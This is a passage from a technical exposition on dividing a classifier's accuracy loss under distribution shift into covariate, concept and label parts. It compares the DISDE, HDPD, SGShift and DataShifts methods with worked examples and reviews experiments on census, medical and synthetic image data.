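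Debiasing also leaves the variance from unequal weights in place. For 100 features that each shift by 0.3, it would produce an interval too wide to use. A better remedy is to ask about a different population. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare source and target labelling on a shared distribution of inputs with density

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

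which is high only where both samples have plenty of data. The source weights are proportional to $q(x)/[p(x)+q(x)]$, which never exceeds 1. In the same example, 10,000 source examples are now worth about 2,000 instead of one, if the densities are known, and accuracy on the shared distribution has an interval of about ±2 points. In exchange, the concept part describes only inputs that are common on both sides. Cai and colleagues give conditions under which their estimates are approximately normal even when a flexible model has to learn the weights.

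The covariance test that Shah and Peters proposed alongside their impossibility theorem turns out to measure nearly the same thing. Pool equally many source and target examples, and let $t$ be 1 for the target and 0 for the source. Predict both $c$ and $t$ from $x$, and average the product of the two prediction errors. With perfect predictions, the expected result is

$$\frac12\int\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\,[\,a_Q(x)-a_P(x)\,]\,dx,$$

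which is the concept part on the shared distribution, up to sign and a constant factor. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared prediction errors to shrink faster than $1/n$, which is again the $n^{-1/4}$ condition if both models are equally good.

### What "only approximately measurable" means

The concept part of a loss is often called only approximately measurable, and for finite samples the phrase can be made exact. Let $\theta$ be the concept part when $p(x)$ changes first, and let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all pairs $(P,Q)$ that the analyst considers possible. One wants an interval $C_n$, calculated from the samples, that satisfies

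$$\Pr(\theta\in C_n)\ge0.95\quad\text{for every }(P,Q)\in\mathcal F$$

and becomes narrower as the samples grow.

If $\mathcal F$ contains every pair of distributions with continuous inputs and matching supports, no 95% confidence interval for $\theta$ is useful. Without concept shift, $\theta$ is zero, so the interval must contain zero at least 95% of the time. A test that detects concept shift whenever the interval excludes zero is therefore valid at the 5% level. By the hardness theorem, such a test detects concept shift at most 5% of the time under any shift, so the interval contains zero in at least 95% of samples even if the true concept part is 20 points.

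If $\mathcal F$ contains only pairs with bounded density ratios and enough structure for the auxiliary models to converge quickly, there are confidence intervals that shrink as $n^{-1/2}$ and reach 95% coverage in large samples. A concept loss of 12 ± 3 points is therefore a measurement, provided the true pair is in $\mathcal F$. The 3-point margin accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that the true pair is outside $\mathcal F$.

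A narrow interval around zero for the concept part does not show that the labelling stayed the same, because opposite changes can cancel. If accuracy rises by ten points on half of the target inputs and falls by ten points on the other half, the concept part is zero, even though $p(y\mid x)$ has changed at every input and retraining might help.

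## Methods that estimate the parts

Several published methods take labelled examples from both source and target, but they return different kinds of results. DISDE and HDPD divide the loss into parts measured in percentage points. SGShift identifies the features whose relationship to the label changed. DataShifts measures two distances and uses them to calculate an upper limit on target error.

### Comparing labels where both samples have data

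DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method by Cai and colleagues, compares source and target labelling on a shared input distribution, $s(x)\propto p(x)\,q(x)/[p(x)+q(x)]$. This distribution is concentrated on inputs that are common in both the source and the target, and it has zero density on inputs that are absent from either one.

The method goes from source to target in three steps. It changes the inputs from $p$ to $s$ under the source's labelling, then changes the labelling, and then changes the inputs from $s$ to $q$ under the target's labelling:

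$$L=\int a_P(x)\,[\,p(x)-s(x)\,]\,dx+\int s(x)\,[\,a_P(x)-a_Q(x)\,]\,dx+\int a_Q(x)\,[\,s(x)-q(x)\,]\,dx.$$

These are a source-to-shared covariate term, a concept term and a shared-to-target covariate term. In the two-group example, easy inputs make up 90% of the source and 50% of the target, which gives them 79.4% of the shared distribution. Accuracy then falls as follows:

| Inputs | Labelling | Accuracy | Drop in this step |
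|---|---|---:|---:|
| Source | Source | 92.5% | – |
| Shared | Source | 89.9% | 2.6 |
| Shared | Target | 81.8% | 8.1 |
| Target | Target | 70.0% | 11.8 |

Nobody can sample from $s$ directly, so DISDE reweights the examples it has. It first trains a domain classifier to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that an example with input $x$ came from the target. Any classifier that outputs probabilities will work. With 1,000 examples each from the source and the target, 900 source inputs and 500 target inputs are easy, so $\pi$ is $500/1400\approx0.357$ for easy inputs. The remaining 100 source inputs and 500 target inputs are hard, so $\pi$ is $500/600\approx0.833$ for hard inputs.

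With equal samples, each source example gets weight $\pi(x)$ and each target example gets weight $1-\pi(x)$. Examples that are hard to place on one side or the other keep a substantial weight, while examples that clearly belong to one side get very little. The classifier is right on 855 easy and 70 hard source examples, so the estimated accuracy on shared inputs with source labelling is

$$\frac{855\times0.357+70\times0.833}{900\times0.357+100\times0.833}\approx89.9\%.$$

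The same calculation on the target examples, with weights of 0.643 and 0.167, gives 81.8%. The first and last accuracies are unweighted averages, and the three terms are the differences between each pair of consecutive accuracies.

If the samples differ in size, $\pi(x)$ also reflects how many examples the analyst happened to collect. Let $\alpha$ be the target's share of the pooled data, $n_Q/(n_P+n_Q)$. The corrected weights for source and target examples are proportional to

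$$w_P=\frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)},\qquad w_Q=\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

A wrong value for this share can badly distort the terms. With 9,000 source examples and 1,000 target examples, $\alpha$ is 0.1. An analyst who entered the source's share, 0.9, would get terms of 9.7, 12.3 and 0.5 points instead of 2.6, 8.1 and 11.8. Both sets sum to 22.5, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the total.

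The domain classifier must also give accurate probabilities, not just correct guesses. If it memorised the pooled examples, $\pi$ would be 0 for every source example and 1 for every target example, and all the weights would be zero. Fitting it on one part of the data and computing the weights on another avoids this.

### Changed labels inside a covariate term

The shared-to-target covariate term uses target labels throughout, so it depends on how the labelling changed. If $p(y\mid x)$ had stayed fixed in the two-group example, this term would be 7.4 points instead of 11.8. The other 4.4 points arise because accuracy fell most on hard inputs, which are more common in the target than in the shared distribution. Adding these 4.4 points to the 8.1-point concept term gives 12.5 points, which is the concept part when $p(x)$ changes first.

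The effect is larger for inputs that are rare in the source. Suppose a group of patients makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target. In the source, the classifier is right on 90% of both this group and the other patients. In the target, it is still right on 90% of the other patients but on only 50% of this group, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Under the source's labelling, accuracy would have stayed at 90% whatever the mix of the two groups. But DISDE assigns only 1.1 points of the loss to concept shift and 18.9 to covariate shift, because the group makes up only 2.9% of the shared distribution.

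This choice is reasonable because only about ten of 1,000 source examples come from the rare group, too few to show whether its labelling changed. Cai and colleagues describe the covariate term as poor performance on examples that were infrequent or unseen in training, which is accurate whatever the cause. Collecting labelled data from the group is sensible either way, but the name "covariate" is not evidence that the old labelling still holds there.

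DISDE also gives definite values for its terms when the loss cannot be divided over all target inputs. In the example of the hospital that treats children, the concept part could be anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 18, because the source had no children. DISDE gives 3.1 points for the source-to-shared term, 8.4 for concept shift and 13.0 for the shared-to-target term, which includes all the errors on children. However, the theorem that justifies the method's confidence intervals assumes that $\pi(x)$ stays away from 0 and 1, which is not true for children.

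Cai and colleagues recommend computing those intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on random resamples of the data. They prove that a version using half the data each time is valid, and conjecture that the ordinary version is too. Their decomposition compares one pair of distributions at a time and works only for performance measures that are averages over examples, so it cannot, for example, divide a change in accuracy on the worst subgroup.

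### Choosing what counts as the input

Cai and colleagues point out that an analyst can define the shared distribution over a few selected inputs, a neural network's internal representation, metadata, or the label itself, instead of all the classifier's inputs. Using the label gives a decomposition for label shift, in which the two outer terms measure the change in class frequencies and the middle term measures the change in $p(x\mid y)$.

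In the screening test, prevalence rose from 10% to 50% while both error rates stayed the same. If the label replaces the input in DISDE, the outer terms are 1.06 and 2.94 points and the middle term is zero, so class frequencies account for the whole 4-point loss. With the test result as the input, DISDE divides the same loss into covariate terms of 5.14 and −1.26 points and a concept term of 0.12 points.

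That small concept term is misleading because two opposite changes almost cancel on the shared distribution. The test became much more reliable for people who test positive (from 47% to 89%) and less reliable for people who test negative (from 98% to 82%). An analyst should therefore look at the change in accuracy within groups of inputs before concluding that the labelling is stable.

### Dividing the loss among groups of variables

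HDPD, the hierarchical decomposition of performance differences by Singh and colleagues, compares the labelling on the target's own inputs instead of a shared distribution. With the inputs divided into baseline variables $W$ and other variables $Z$, as before, let $A_{100}$ be accuracy with the target's $p(W)$ and the source's $p(Z\mid W)$ and $p(Y\mid W,Z)$, and define the other accuracies in the same way. Then

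$$L=(A_{000}-A_{100})+(A_{100}-A_{110})+(A_{110}-A_{111}).$$

Suppose $W$ is whether a patient is old, and $Z$ is whether the patient takes a certain drug. In the source, 20% of patients are old, and 10% of young patients and 50% of old ones take the drug. The classifier is right on 90% of patients who do not take the drug and 70% of those who do, so source accuracy is 86.4%. In the target, half the patients are old, 30% of young patients and 70% of old ones take the drug, and accuracy on patients who take it is only 60%.

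Changing the age mix lowers accuracy by 2.4 points to 84%, then changing the prescribing lowers it by 4 points to 80%, and then changing the outcomes lowers it by 5 points to 75%. DISDE would not separate the effect of the age mix from that of the prescribing. The distinction matters because a hospital can change its prescribing but not its patients' ages.

Singh and colleagues estimate $A_{100}$ and $A_{110}$ with the debiased formula given earlier for $A_M$, using $W$ alone as the input for $A_{100}$ and both $W$ and $Z$ for $A_{110}$. The formula requires every kind of input in the target to occur in the source, with a bounded density ratio. Where that fails, they suggest restricting the analysis to the region the source and target share, as DISDE does.

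### Scoring individual variables

HDPD then asks which variables in $Z$ explain each change. For concept shift, let $\Delta(w,z)$ be the change in conditional accuracy at a given input. For any subset $s$ of the variables, the method constructs a partial shift, a hypothetical change in labelling that involves only those variables, and calculates the change $\Delta_s(w,z)$ that it would cause. The score of the subset is

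$$v(s)=1-\frac{E_Q\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta)^2\big]}{E_Q\big[\Delta^2\big]}.$$

The score resembles the $R^2$ of a regression, except that its baseline is no change in accuracy. A score of 1 means the partial shift reproduces the change in accuracy at every input.

The score depends on where accuracy changed as well as on the average change. In the two-group example, accuracy fell by 5 points on easy inputs and 20 on hard ones, and the target contains equal numbers of each. A partial shift that lowered accuracy by 12.5 points everywhere would have the right average but score $1-56.25/212.5\approx0.74$. One that lowered accuracy by 20 points on easy inputs and 5 on hard ones would have the same average but score −0.06, slightly worse than assuming no change. Squaring also prevents gains and losses on different inputs from cancelling.

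Defining a partial change in labelling takes some care. An analyst who wanted only age to have changed could not simply predict the target's outcomes from age. That would remove the effect of every other variable, and would show a shift even if the labelling had stayed the same. Singh and colleagues therefore keep the risk that the source assigned to each patient, $r(w,z)=p(Y=1\mid w,z)$. In their partial shift, the new risk depends only on this old risk, $W$ and the chosen variables $Z_s$:

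$$p_s(y\mid w,z)=q\big(y\mid w,z_s,\,r=r(w,z)\big).$$

The other variables can affect the outcome only through the old risk. Even an empty set of variables can have a positive score, for instance if readmission risk is lower for everyone in the target by an amount that depends on the old risk. To estimate the score, the method sorts the old risk into 20 bins, because without binning the score is not smooth enough for the usual debiasing theory.

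The scores for the change in $p(Z\mid W)$ work similarly, comparing accuracy changes across values of $W$. The partial shift uses the target's distribution of $Z_s$ and keeps the source's distribution of the remaining variables given $Z_s$. This assumes that $Z_s$ causally precedes the other variables, which the analyst generally cannot check from the data. HDPD cannot score the baseline variables in $W$ because it uses them to define the groups it compares.

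A Shapley value then averages each variable's contribution to the score over the subsets of other variables it could be added to. The result is a share of explained variation, so a variable with a value of 0.6 does not necessarily account for 60% of the accuracy lost. Scoring every subset would take too long with many variables, so the method samples subsets and widens its intervals to allow for the sampling error.

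### How HDPD did in simulations

Singh and colleagues compared debiased with plug-in intervals in a simulation with four independent, normally distributed variables whose means differed between source and target. They generated the labels from logistic regressions with different coefficients for source and target. Only the debiased intervals approached the intended 90% coverage, both for the terms of the overall loss and for the scores of single variables.

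A different simulation tested whether the variable scores identify the right cause. One variable, $Z_1$, influenced another, $Z_2$, and the distribution of $Z_2$ changed only because that of $Z_1$ did. Singh and colleagues found that HDPD ranked $Z_1$ higher, and that its partial shift for $Z_1$ explained all the variation. A test for differences in means, the Oaxaca–Blinder method and a Shapley method based on average performance all ranked $Z_2$ higher. This case is favourable to HDPD because the simulated causal order matched the one assumed in HDPD's partial shift for $Z_1$.

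For concept shift, an early version of the study compared two coefficients, one that fell from 2 to 0.8 and one that changed sign, from 0.4 to −0.4. A logistic regression singled out the first, which had changed more, while HDPD gave more importance to the second. The two methods measure different things, since a coefficient describes the log-odds of the label and HDPD's scores describe changes in the classifier's accuracy.

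Singh and colleagues also checked the rankings by revising the model with each method's top one, two or three variables. The revisions based on HDPD performed best. This supports using the rankings to guide repairs. However, the comparison somewhat favours HDPD, because each revision predicted target outcomes from the old risk, $W$ and the chosen variables, which is the same form that HDPD's partial shifts take.

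### Attributing concept shift to a few features

HDPD needs models of accuracy on both sides, and the target sample is often too small to fit one well. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, present SGShift, which keeps the source model and uses target labels only to learn a correction. They assume that

$$g\big(E_Q[y\mid x]\big)=h(x)+\phi(x)\cdot\delta.$$

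For a yes-or-no label, $g$ would typically convert a probability to log-odds, and $h(x)$ is the source model's prediction on that scale. The vector $\phi(x)$ lists the terms the correction may use, by default the standardised features themselves. SGShift estimates their coefficients $\delta$ by minimising

$$\frac1{n_Q}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{target}}\ell\big(h(x_j)+\phi(x_j)\cdot\delta,\;y_j\big)+\lambda\sum_k|\delta_k|,$$

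where $\ell$ is the prediction loss. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are the ones that the method reports as shifted.

SGShift does not have to relearn the unchanged effects, which is an advantage over fitting separate models to source and target and comparing them. If risk depends on fifty features and the effect of only one has changed, the difference between two separately fitted models contains fifty estimation errors, which can make the real change hard to find. If SGShift's assumed form is right and standard technical conditions hold, the total squared error in $\delta$ is at most of order $a\log K/n_Q$, where $a$ is the number of terms that changed and $K$ is the number of candidates. Increasing $K$ from 100 to 10,000 only doubles this bound.

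The coefficients do not measure lost accuracy. In the two-group example, suppose the classifier labels easy inputs healthy and hard inputs sick. The risk of being sick then rises from 5% to 10% on easy inputs and falls from 70% to 50% on hard ones. The log-odds change by nearly equal amounts, 0.75 and −0.85, but accuracy falls by 5 points on easy inputs and 20 on hard ones.

By Bayes' theorem, label shift adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds, so no feature is responsible. In the screening example, the odds of being sick rise from 1:9 to 1:1, which adds $\log 9\approx2.2$ to every patient's log-odds. A constant term in the correction would capture this, but the default list contains one term per feature and no constant.

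### When the source model is wrong

SGShift's correction equals the change in labelling only if $h(x)$ describes the source correctly at the target's inputs. For example, if a model fitted mainly to young patients underestimates risk in old ones, and the target has more old patients, the correction will include age even if the risk at every age is unchanged. This looks like concept shift, but it is an error the model already had, which covariate shift has made more visible.

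A variant called SGShift-A aims to separate the two by fitting a correction $\omega$ that applies to both source and target, and a correction $\delta$ that applies only to the target. It penalises $\omega$ less, so that $\omega$ absorbs an error present in both. This works only if the error is similar in the source and target, and the source contains enough examples to reveal it.

Another variant, SGShift-K, guards against chance findings by adding an artificial "knockoff" copy of each feature. The copy has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the label beyond what the real features carry. SGShift-K reports a real feature only if it is more useful than its copy. If the analyst can generate valid copies, this controls the expected share of reported features that are false discoveries.

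Lyu and colleagues tested all three versions on datasets about hospital readmission, COVID-19 and hospital costs. They replaced the real labels with simulated ones so that they knew which features had shifted, and scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a shifted feature above an unshifted one. When few features shifted, SGShift-K scored between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the dataset and on whether the fitted model was the same type as the one that generated the labels. The best competing method in each setting scored between 0.76 and 0.83.

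SGShift-K also scored between 0.82 and 0.95 when more than 60% of the features shifted, which violates the assumption that the change is sparse. Plain SGShift was less reliable. On the COVID-19 data with many shifted features and matching model types, it scored 0.80, while a competitor that compared Shapley values from separate source and target models scored 0.86.

The method can work with small target samples. On the hospital-cost data, SGShift-K found more than half of the shifted features with 100 target examples and more than 85% with 500, while wrongly selecting 5% of the unshifted features. All these tests changed the labels on the same scale $g$ that SGShift uses for its correction, so they measure how well it finds shifts of roughly the kind it assumes.

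On the real labels, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance with fewer than a third of the features, and sometimes with only one. In 87 other cases, where a model for one US state did worse in another, it always needed fewer than half of the features. Reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the loss in the medical datasets, and reweighting for label shift recovered less than 25% on average. Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither covariate nor label shift alone can explain the losses.

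This evidence for concept shift has two weaknesses. Training on target labels can correct a source model's existing errors as well as adapt it to new labelling, so recovering 90% of a loss does not mean concept shift caused 90% of it. Reweighting can also fail even without concept shift, because a few examples carry most of the weight, and Lyu and colleagues think the samples were probably too small for it.

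The SGShift paper also examines whether the reported features make medical sense. When the method compared data from before and after the Omicron variant of COVID-19 arrived, its top feature was respiratory failure, whose link to hospitalisation had weakened. This fits other evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. According to the paper, SGShift finds differences in prediction and is not designed to identify biological causes.

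### Pairing source inputs with target inputs

DISDE, HDPD and SGShift all struggle where only the target has data. The DataShifts algorithm of Chen and Xia avoids the problem by comparing labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. It chooses a transport plan $\gamma$, which pairs the source's probability with the target's, by minimising

$$\int d(x,x')\,d\gamma(x,x')+\beta\,H(\gamma\mid p\otimes q).$$

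Here $x$ is a source input, $x'$ is the target input paired with it, and $d$ is the distance between them. The quantity $H$ measures how far the plan departs from pairing inputs at random. If $\beta$ is zero, two plans can have the same total distance but imply different amounts of concept shift. Any positive $\beta$ makes the best plan, $\gamma^*$, unique. A larger $\beta$ also speeds up the calculation. On one dataset, the results varied by only about 1% as Chen and Xia changed $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.2.

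The measure of covariate shift, $S_{\text{cov}}$, is the minimum itself, which is roughly the average distance within pairs. The measure of concept shift is the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs:

$$S_{\text{cpt}}=\int W_1\big(p(y\mid x),\,q(y\mid x')\big)\,d\gamma^*(x,x').$$

For yes-or-no labels coded as 0 and 1, $W_1$ is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

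Chen and Xia then bound the target error:

$$\text{error}_Q\le\text{error}_P+L_h L'_\ell\,S_{\text{cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\text{cpt}}.$$

The constant $L_h$ limits how much the model's prediction can change per unit of distance, while $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ limit how much the loss can change with the prediction and the label, respectively. For each pair, moving the example from $x$ to $x'$ changes its loss by at most $L_hL'_\ell$ times the distance, and changing its label adds at most $L_\ell$ times the difference in labels. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

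A classifier that switches abruptly between classes has no finite $L_h$ on continuous inputs. Chen and Xia therefore apply the bound to smooth outputs, such as predicted probabilities, and their experiments measure absolute error rather than accuracy.

### A bound is not a division of the loss

The two-group example shows how loose the bound can be. Place the groups one unit apart, and let the classifier again call easy inputs healthy and hard inputs sick. With negligible $\beta$, the best plan leaves 60% of the probability where it is and moves 40% from easy to hard, so $S_{\text{cov}}$ is 0.4. The difference in risk is 0.05 for the half of the probability that stays easy, 0.20 for the tenth that stays hard, and $0.50-0.05=0.45$ for the part that moves. This gives

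$$S_{\text{cpt}}=0.5\times0.05+0.1\times0.20+0.4\times0.45=0.225.$$

All the constants are 1 here, so target error can be at most $7.5+40+22.5=70\%$, a loss of 62.5 points. The actual target error is 30%, a loss of 22.5 points, and the bound does not show how that loss divides between covariate and concept shift.

The concept measure can be large even when $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed. If the risk had stayed at 5% on easy inputs and 70% on hard ones, the 40% of probability mass that moves would still pair inputs whose risks differ by 0.65. $S_{\text{cpt}}$ would then be 0.26, higher than the 0.225 when the labelling did change. Chen and Xia prove that their measure matches the usual one when source and target inputs have the same distribution, the inputs determine the labels and $\beta$ is zero. When the input distributions differ, $S_{\text{cpt}}$ also reflects how risk varies across inputs.

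Neither measure shows whether accuracy rose or fell. With the labelling fixed, moving from 90% easy inputs to 50% lowers accuracy by ten points and moving back raises it by ten, but $S_{\text{cov}}$ is 0.4 and $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is 0.26 in both directions.

Noisy labels add the upward bias described in the previous section. In the two-group example, the paired labels differ 32% of the time, so the estimate of $S_{\text{cpt}}$ approaches 0.32 instead of 0.225. Chen and Xia prove that the bias $b$ satisfies

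$$0\le b\le\sqrt{I_P}+\sqrt{I_Q},$$

where $I_P$ and $I_Q$ are the smallest mean squared errors that any predictor could achieve on the source and the target.

They measured the bias in a simulation with 10,000 examples per side and numerical labels whose mean rose by exactly 1. The estimate was too high by 0.04 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, by 0.14 at 0.5, by 0.49 at 1, and by 1.45 at 2, which is more than the shift itself. The bias always stayed within the theoretical limit, but that limit is loose, and calculating it requires knowing how noisy the labels are.

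### DataShifts on enzymes, coloured digits and images in different styles

Chen and Xia first applied the algorithm to data from a competition to predict the temperature at which a mutated enzyme changes state. The data covered about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on the 60 families with the lowest pretraining error and tested it on each of the other 120. The bound was slightly above the actual error for most families, and the two rose and fell together.

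They attribute the poor results in the competition to large concept shift between families. The bound contains a large concept term, but that term also includes measurement noise and differences in stability between the enzymes that the algorithm paired. Choosing the easiest families as the source also made some increase in error likely. The experiment provides more support for using the bound to warn of high error than for attributing that error to concept shift.

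ColoredMNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and the relationship between colour and label varies by domain. PACS contains 9,991 images of objects in several styles. Chen and Xia measured the shifts in the network's internal representation, which has 128 dimensions for ColoredMNIST and 2,048 for PACS, and recorded the bound repeatedly during training. They compared ordinary training with CORAL and MMD, two methods that make the representations of different domains more alike.

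On ColoredMNIST the bound followed the test error closely, and CORAL and MMD tended to have lower bounds and lower errors. On PACS the bound was much looser, but it still rose and fell with the error within each training run. So even where the bound is too high to be informative by itself, it may help to compare versions of one model.

These measurements depend on the representation as well as the data. Training changes the distances between images, which changes the pairs and both shift measures, so two networks can give different amounts of covariate and concept shift for the same two sets of images.

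### Choosing a method

A team deciding whether to collect new kinds of examples or relabel old ones needs terms in percentage points, which only DISDE and HDPD provide. Neither reports label shift as an extra part of the same total, and Singh and colleagues leave decompositions based on class frequencies to future work. The methods' requirements are as follows:

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | What it assumes | Label shift |
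|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISDE | Two covariate terms and a concept term on shared inputs, in points | Labelled examples from both sides and a domain classifier | Some overlap and accurate domain probabilities | A separate analysis, with the label in place of the input |
| HDPD | Terms for $p(W)$, $p(Z\mid W)$ and $p(Y\mid W,Z)$, in points, and scores for variables in $Z$ | Labelled examples from both sides and a choice of $W$ and $Z$ | The source covers the target's inputs, the auxiliary models are accurate, and the partial shifts have a suitable form | No separate term |
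| SGShift | The features behind a concept shift, and a corrected model | A source model and labelled target examples; SGShift-A also needs labelled source examples | The correction has the chosen form and involves few features, and the source model is right at target inputs or has errors common to both sides | No separate term; a reweighting check alongside the method |
| DataShifts | Two shift measures and an upper bound on target error | Labelled examples from both sides, a distance between inputs and, for the bound, source error and limits on how fast predictions and loss change | Distances are meaningful and labels have little noise | No separate term; it can raise both measures |

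## Experiments in which the shift is known

With most real data, nobody knows how much of a loss is covariate shift and how much is concept shift, so nobody can check whether a method divided it correctly. Some researchers therefore create the shift themselves and test whether a method finds what they changed. How much of the right answer they know depends on the change they make. If they select people by age, and age is one of the inputs, only $p(x)$ changes and the whole loss is covariate shift. If they hide a variable, they create a concept shift, but they don't know how many points of accuracy the model should lose because of it.

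### Three shifts in census data

Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE, compares source and target labelling on shared inputs. They tested it on 2018 US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person is employed. They built three shifts, decomposed the accuracy loss from each, and tried one remedy for each. The terms below are in percentage points, with bootstrap standard errors between 0.3 and 1.0.

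| Constructed shift | Source-to-shared | Concept | Shared-to-target | Target accuracy before and after the remedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Education left out, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25 in the source | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 66% → 73% |
| People up to 25 oversampled in the source | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 69% → 80% |

People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so leaving it out of the model's inputs creates a concept shift. DISDE attributed 6.29 of the 8.4 accuracy points lost to concept shift. Cai and colleagues then added education, trained a new model on West Virginia data alone, and raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

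This confirms that the model lacked useful information about education, and that data from West Virginia were good enough once they included it. It doesn't confirm the figure of 6.29. Adding education made the model more accurate overall, and a variable that predicts employment equally well in both states would raise accuracy in Maryland even if it caused none of the loss. The states may also differ in other ways that affect $p(y\mid x)$, such as their job markets. A more direct check would be to repeat the decomposition with education included and see how much of the concept term remains.

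Cai and colleagues trained a model on people aged up to 25 and applied it to the general population. DISDE correctly estimated the concept term at about zero and attributed nearly all of the 17.4-point accuracy loss to inputs that were rare or absent in the source. Age was the most important variable for telling source from target.

However, the shared inputs here are only people up to 25, so the concept term would have been about zero even if older people had followed a completely different labelling rule. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, but this doesn't rule out concept shift, because new labelled data from the target would also help in that case.

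**Oversampling the young.** In the third test, the source included all ages but had too many young people. The concept term was 0.27 points with a standard error of about 1, which is compatible with the true value of zero but also with a concept loss of 2 points. Cai and colleagues reweighted the source to resemble the general population and fitted a new model, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. This gain is better evidence of covariate shift than the second remedy provides, because the new model learned only from source labels. It probably would not have gained 11 points if those labels had been badly wrong for the target.

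Those 11 points are more than the entire loss of 7.45 points, so they can't measure the covariate part. The reweighted model did better on the general population than the original model did on its own source, where accuracy was about 76.5%. One likely reason is that Cai and colleagues limited each decision tree in their model to two successive questions. Such a simple model can't fit everyone well, and the weights determine whom it fits. The target in the second test was the same general population, so the 73% accuracy there was not the best achievable.

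Cai and colleagues took the larger source-to-shared term in the third test (2.03 points, against 0.23 in the second) as a sign that reweighting might be enough. But the shared-to-target term, for which they recommend collecting new data, was still more than twice as large. An analyst who saw only this decomposition might have paid for data that turned out to be unnecessary.

The three attributions changed little under two alternatives to Cai and colleagues' definition of the shared distribution. One alternative is proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, and the other keeps every input whose density ratio is not too extreme. A stricter test of the attributions would apply the same remedies to different shifts. If reweighting had worked just as well for Maryland, for example, the concept attribution there would look doubtful.

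### Changing class frequencies and adding noise

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, built an artificial image distribution for which they could calculate the probability of each label. They trained one normalizing flow per class on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns random noise into images through reversible steps, so it can generate images and compute the exact density of any image. The density under each class's flow is $p(x\mid y)$, and Bayes' theorem then gives $p(y\mid x)$.

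These probabilities are exact for the generated images, not for real photographs. Khorasani and colleagues smooth them for these three classes with a temperature of 500, so they are less extreme than the probabilities computed from the flows alone. The best possible classifier would be right on 99.77% of the generated images.

They then trained an image classifier on sets of 5,000 generated images. They changed the class frequencies, added random noise to the pixels, or did both. The test set was always the same 2,000 images, with balanced classes and no added noise. The altered images are therefore the source and the unaltered ones are the target, which reverses the usual design.

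In the table, the noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training class frequencies from equal frequencies, which measures how much the two differ. It is given in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Training data | Divergence of class frequencies | Accuracy on held-out data of the same kind | Accuracy on the test set |
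|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced, no noise | about 0 | 98.20% | 97.67% |
| Classes 50/30/20 | 0.070 | 98.40% | 97.45% |
| Classes 70/20/10 | 0.293 | 98.80% | 97.38% |
| Noise 0.05 | about 0 | 98.13% | 97.58% |
| Noise 0.10 | about 0 | 98.00% | 95.70% |
| Noise 0.15 | about 0 | 98.03% | 76.92% |
| Classes 50/30/20 and noise 0.05 | 0.070 | 98.80% | 97.03% |
| Classes 70/20/10 and noise 0.10 | 0.293 | 99.27% | 95.65% |

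Even the most unequal class frequencies lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Noise lowered it by about 2 points at level 0.10 and by about 20 at level 0.15. The last figure is uncertain because it is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 13 points.

These figures compare classifiers trained on different data, so they do not measure how much accuracy one classifier loses when its inputs change. That loss can be estimated from the held-out accuracies. The classifier trained on 70/20/10 classes scored 98.80% on held-out images with those frequencies and 97.38% on the test set, a loss of 1.4 points. The unshifted classifier also scored 0.5 points lower on the test set than on held-out images, so the shift probably accounts for about 0.9 points. That is still small, but it is about three times the 0.28 points from the comparison between classifiers.

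Class frequencies matter little here because the animals are easy to tell apart. If a classifier recognises nearly every member of every class, changing the class frequencies cannot lower its accuracy much. The 4-point loss in the screening test came from a shift of 0.37 nats on the same scale, not much larger than the 0.29-nat shift that had so little effect here.

**Does noise leave the labelling unchanged?** Khorasani and colleagues describe the noise both as covariate shift and as a change in $p(x\mid y)$, but it can also change $p(y\mid x)$. Let $x$ be a clean image and $x'$ the noisy image made from it, which keeps the label. The labelling of noisy images is then

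$$\tilde p(y\mid x')=\int p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid x')\,dx,$$

where $p(x\mid x')$ is the probability density that the clean image behind $x'$ was $x$. A noisy image therefore takes on the average label probabilities of all the clean images it could have come from. These generally differ from the probabilities for a clean image with exactly the same pixels.

Adding noise to the inputs can change $p(y\mid x)$. Suppose that people are ill exactly when their true value on some measurement is above zero. A noisy reading of 0.05 may come from a healthy person with a true value of −0.05, so illness is no longer certain at that reading. At readings far from zero, the probability of illness hardly changes. Most generated animals are far from any boundary between classes, so the noise probably changes $p(y\mid x)$ only slightly. One could check this with the flows, which also assign a density to noisy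 images.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size. They say that noise at level 0.15 has a divergence comparable to that of unequal class frequencies. But according to their appendix, they calculate divergence from class frequencies alone, so it doesn't register noise at all. They also report that divergence explains only 4% of the variation in accuracy loss, which is unsurprising because noise was the most harmful change.

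For a pure label shift, the divergence of the class frequencies equals the divergence of the whole joint distribution, so the largest label shift has a total divergence of 0.29 nats. Noise changes nearly all of an image's 196,608 pixel values, and its divergence over whole images is probably far larger. The results could therefore simply mean that larger shifts reduce accuracy more.

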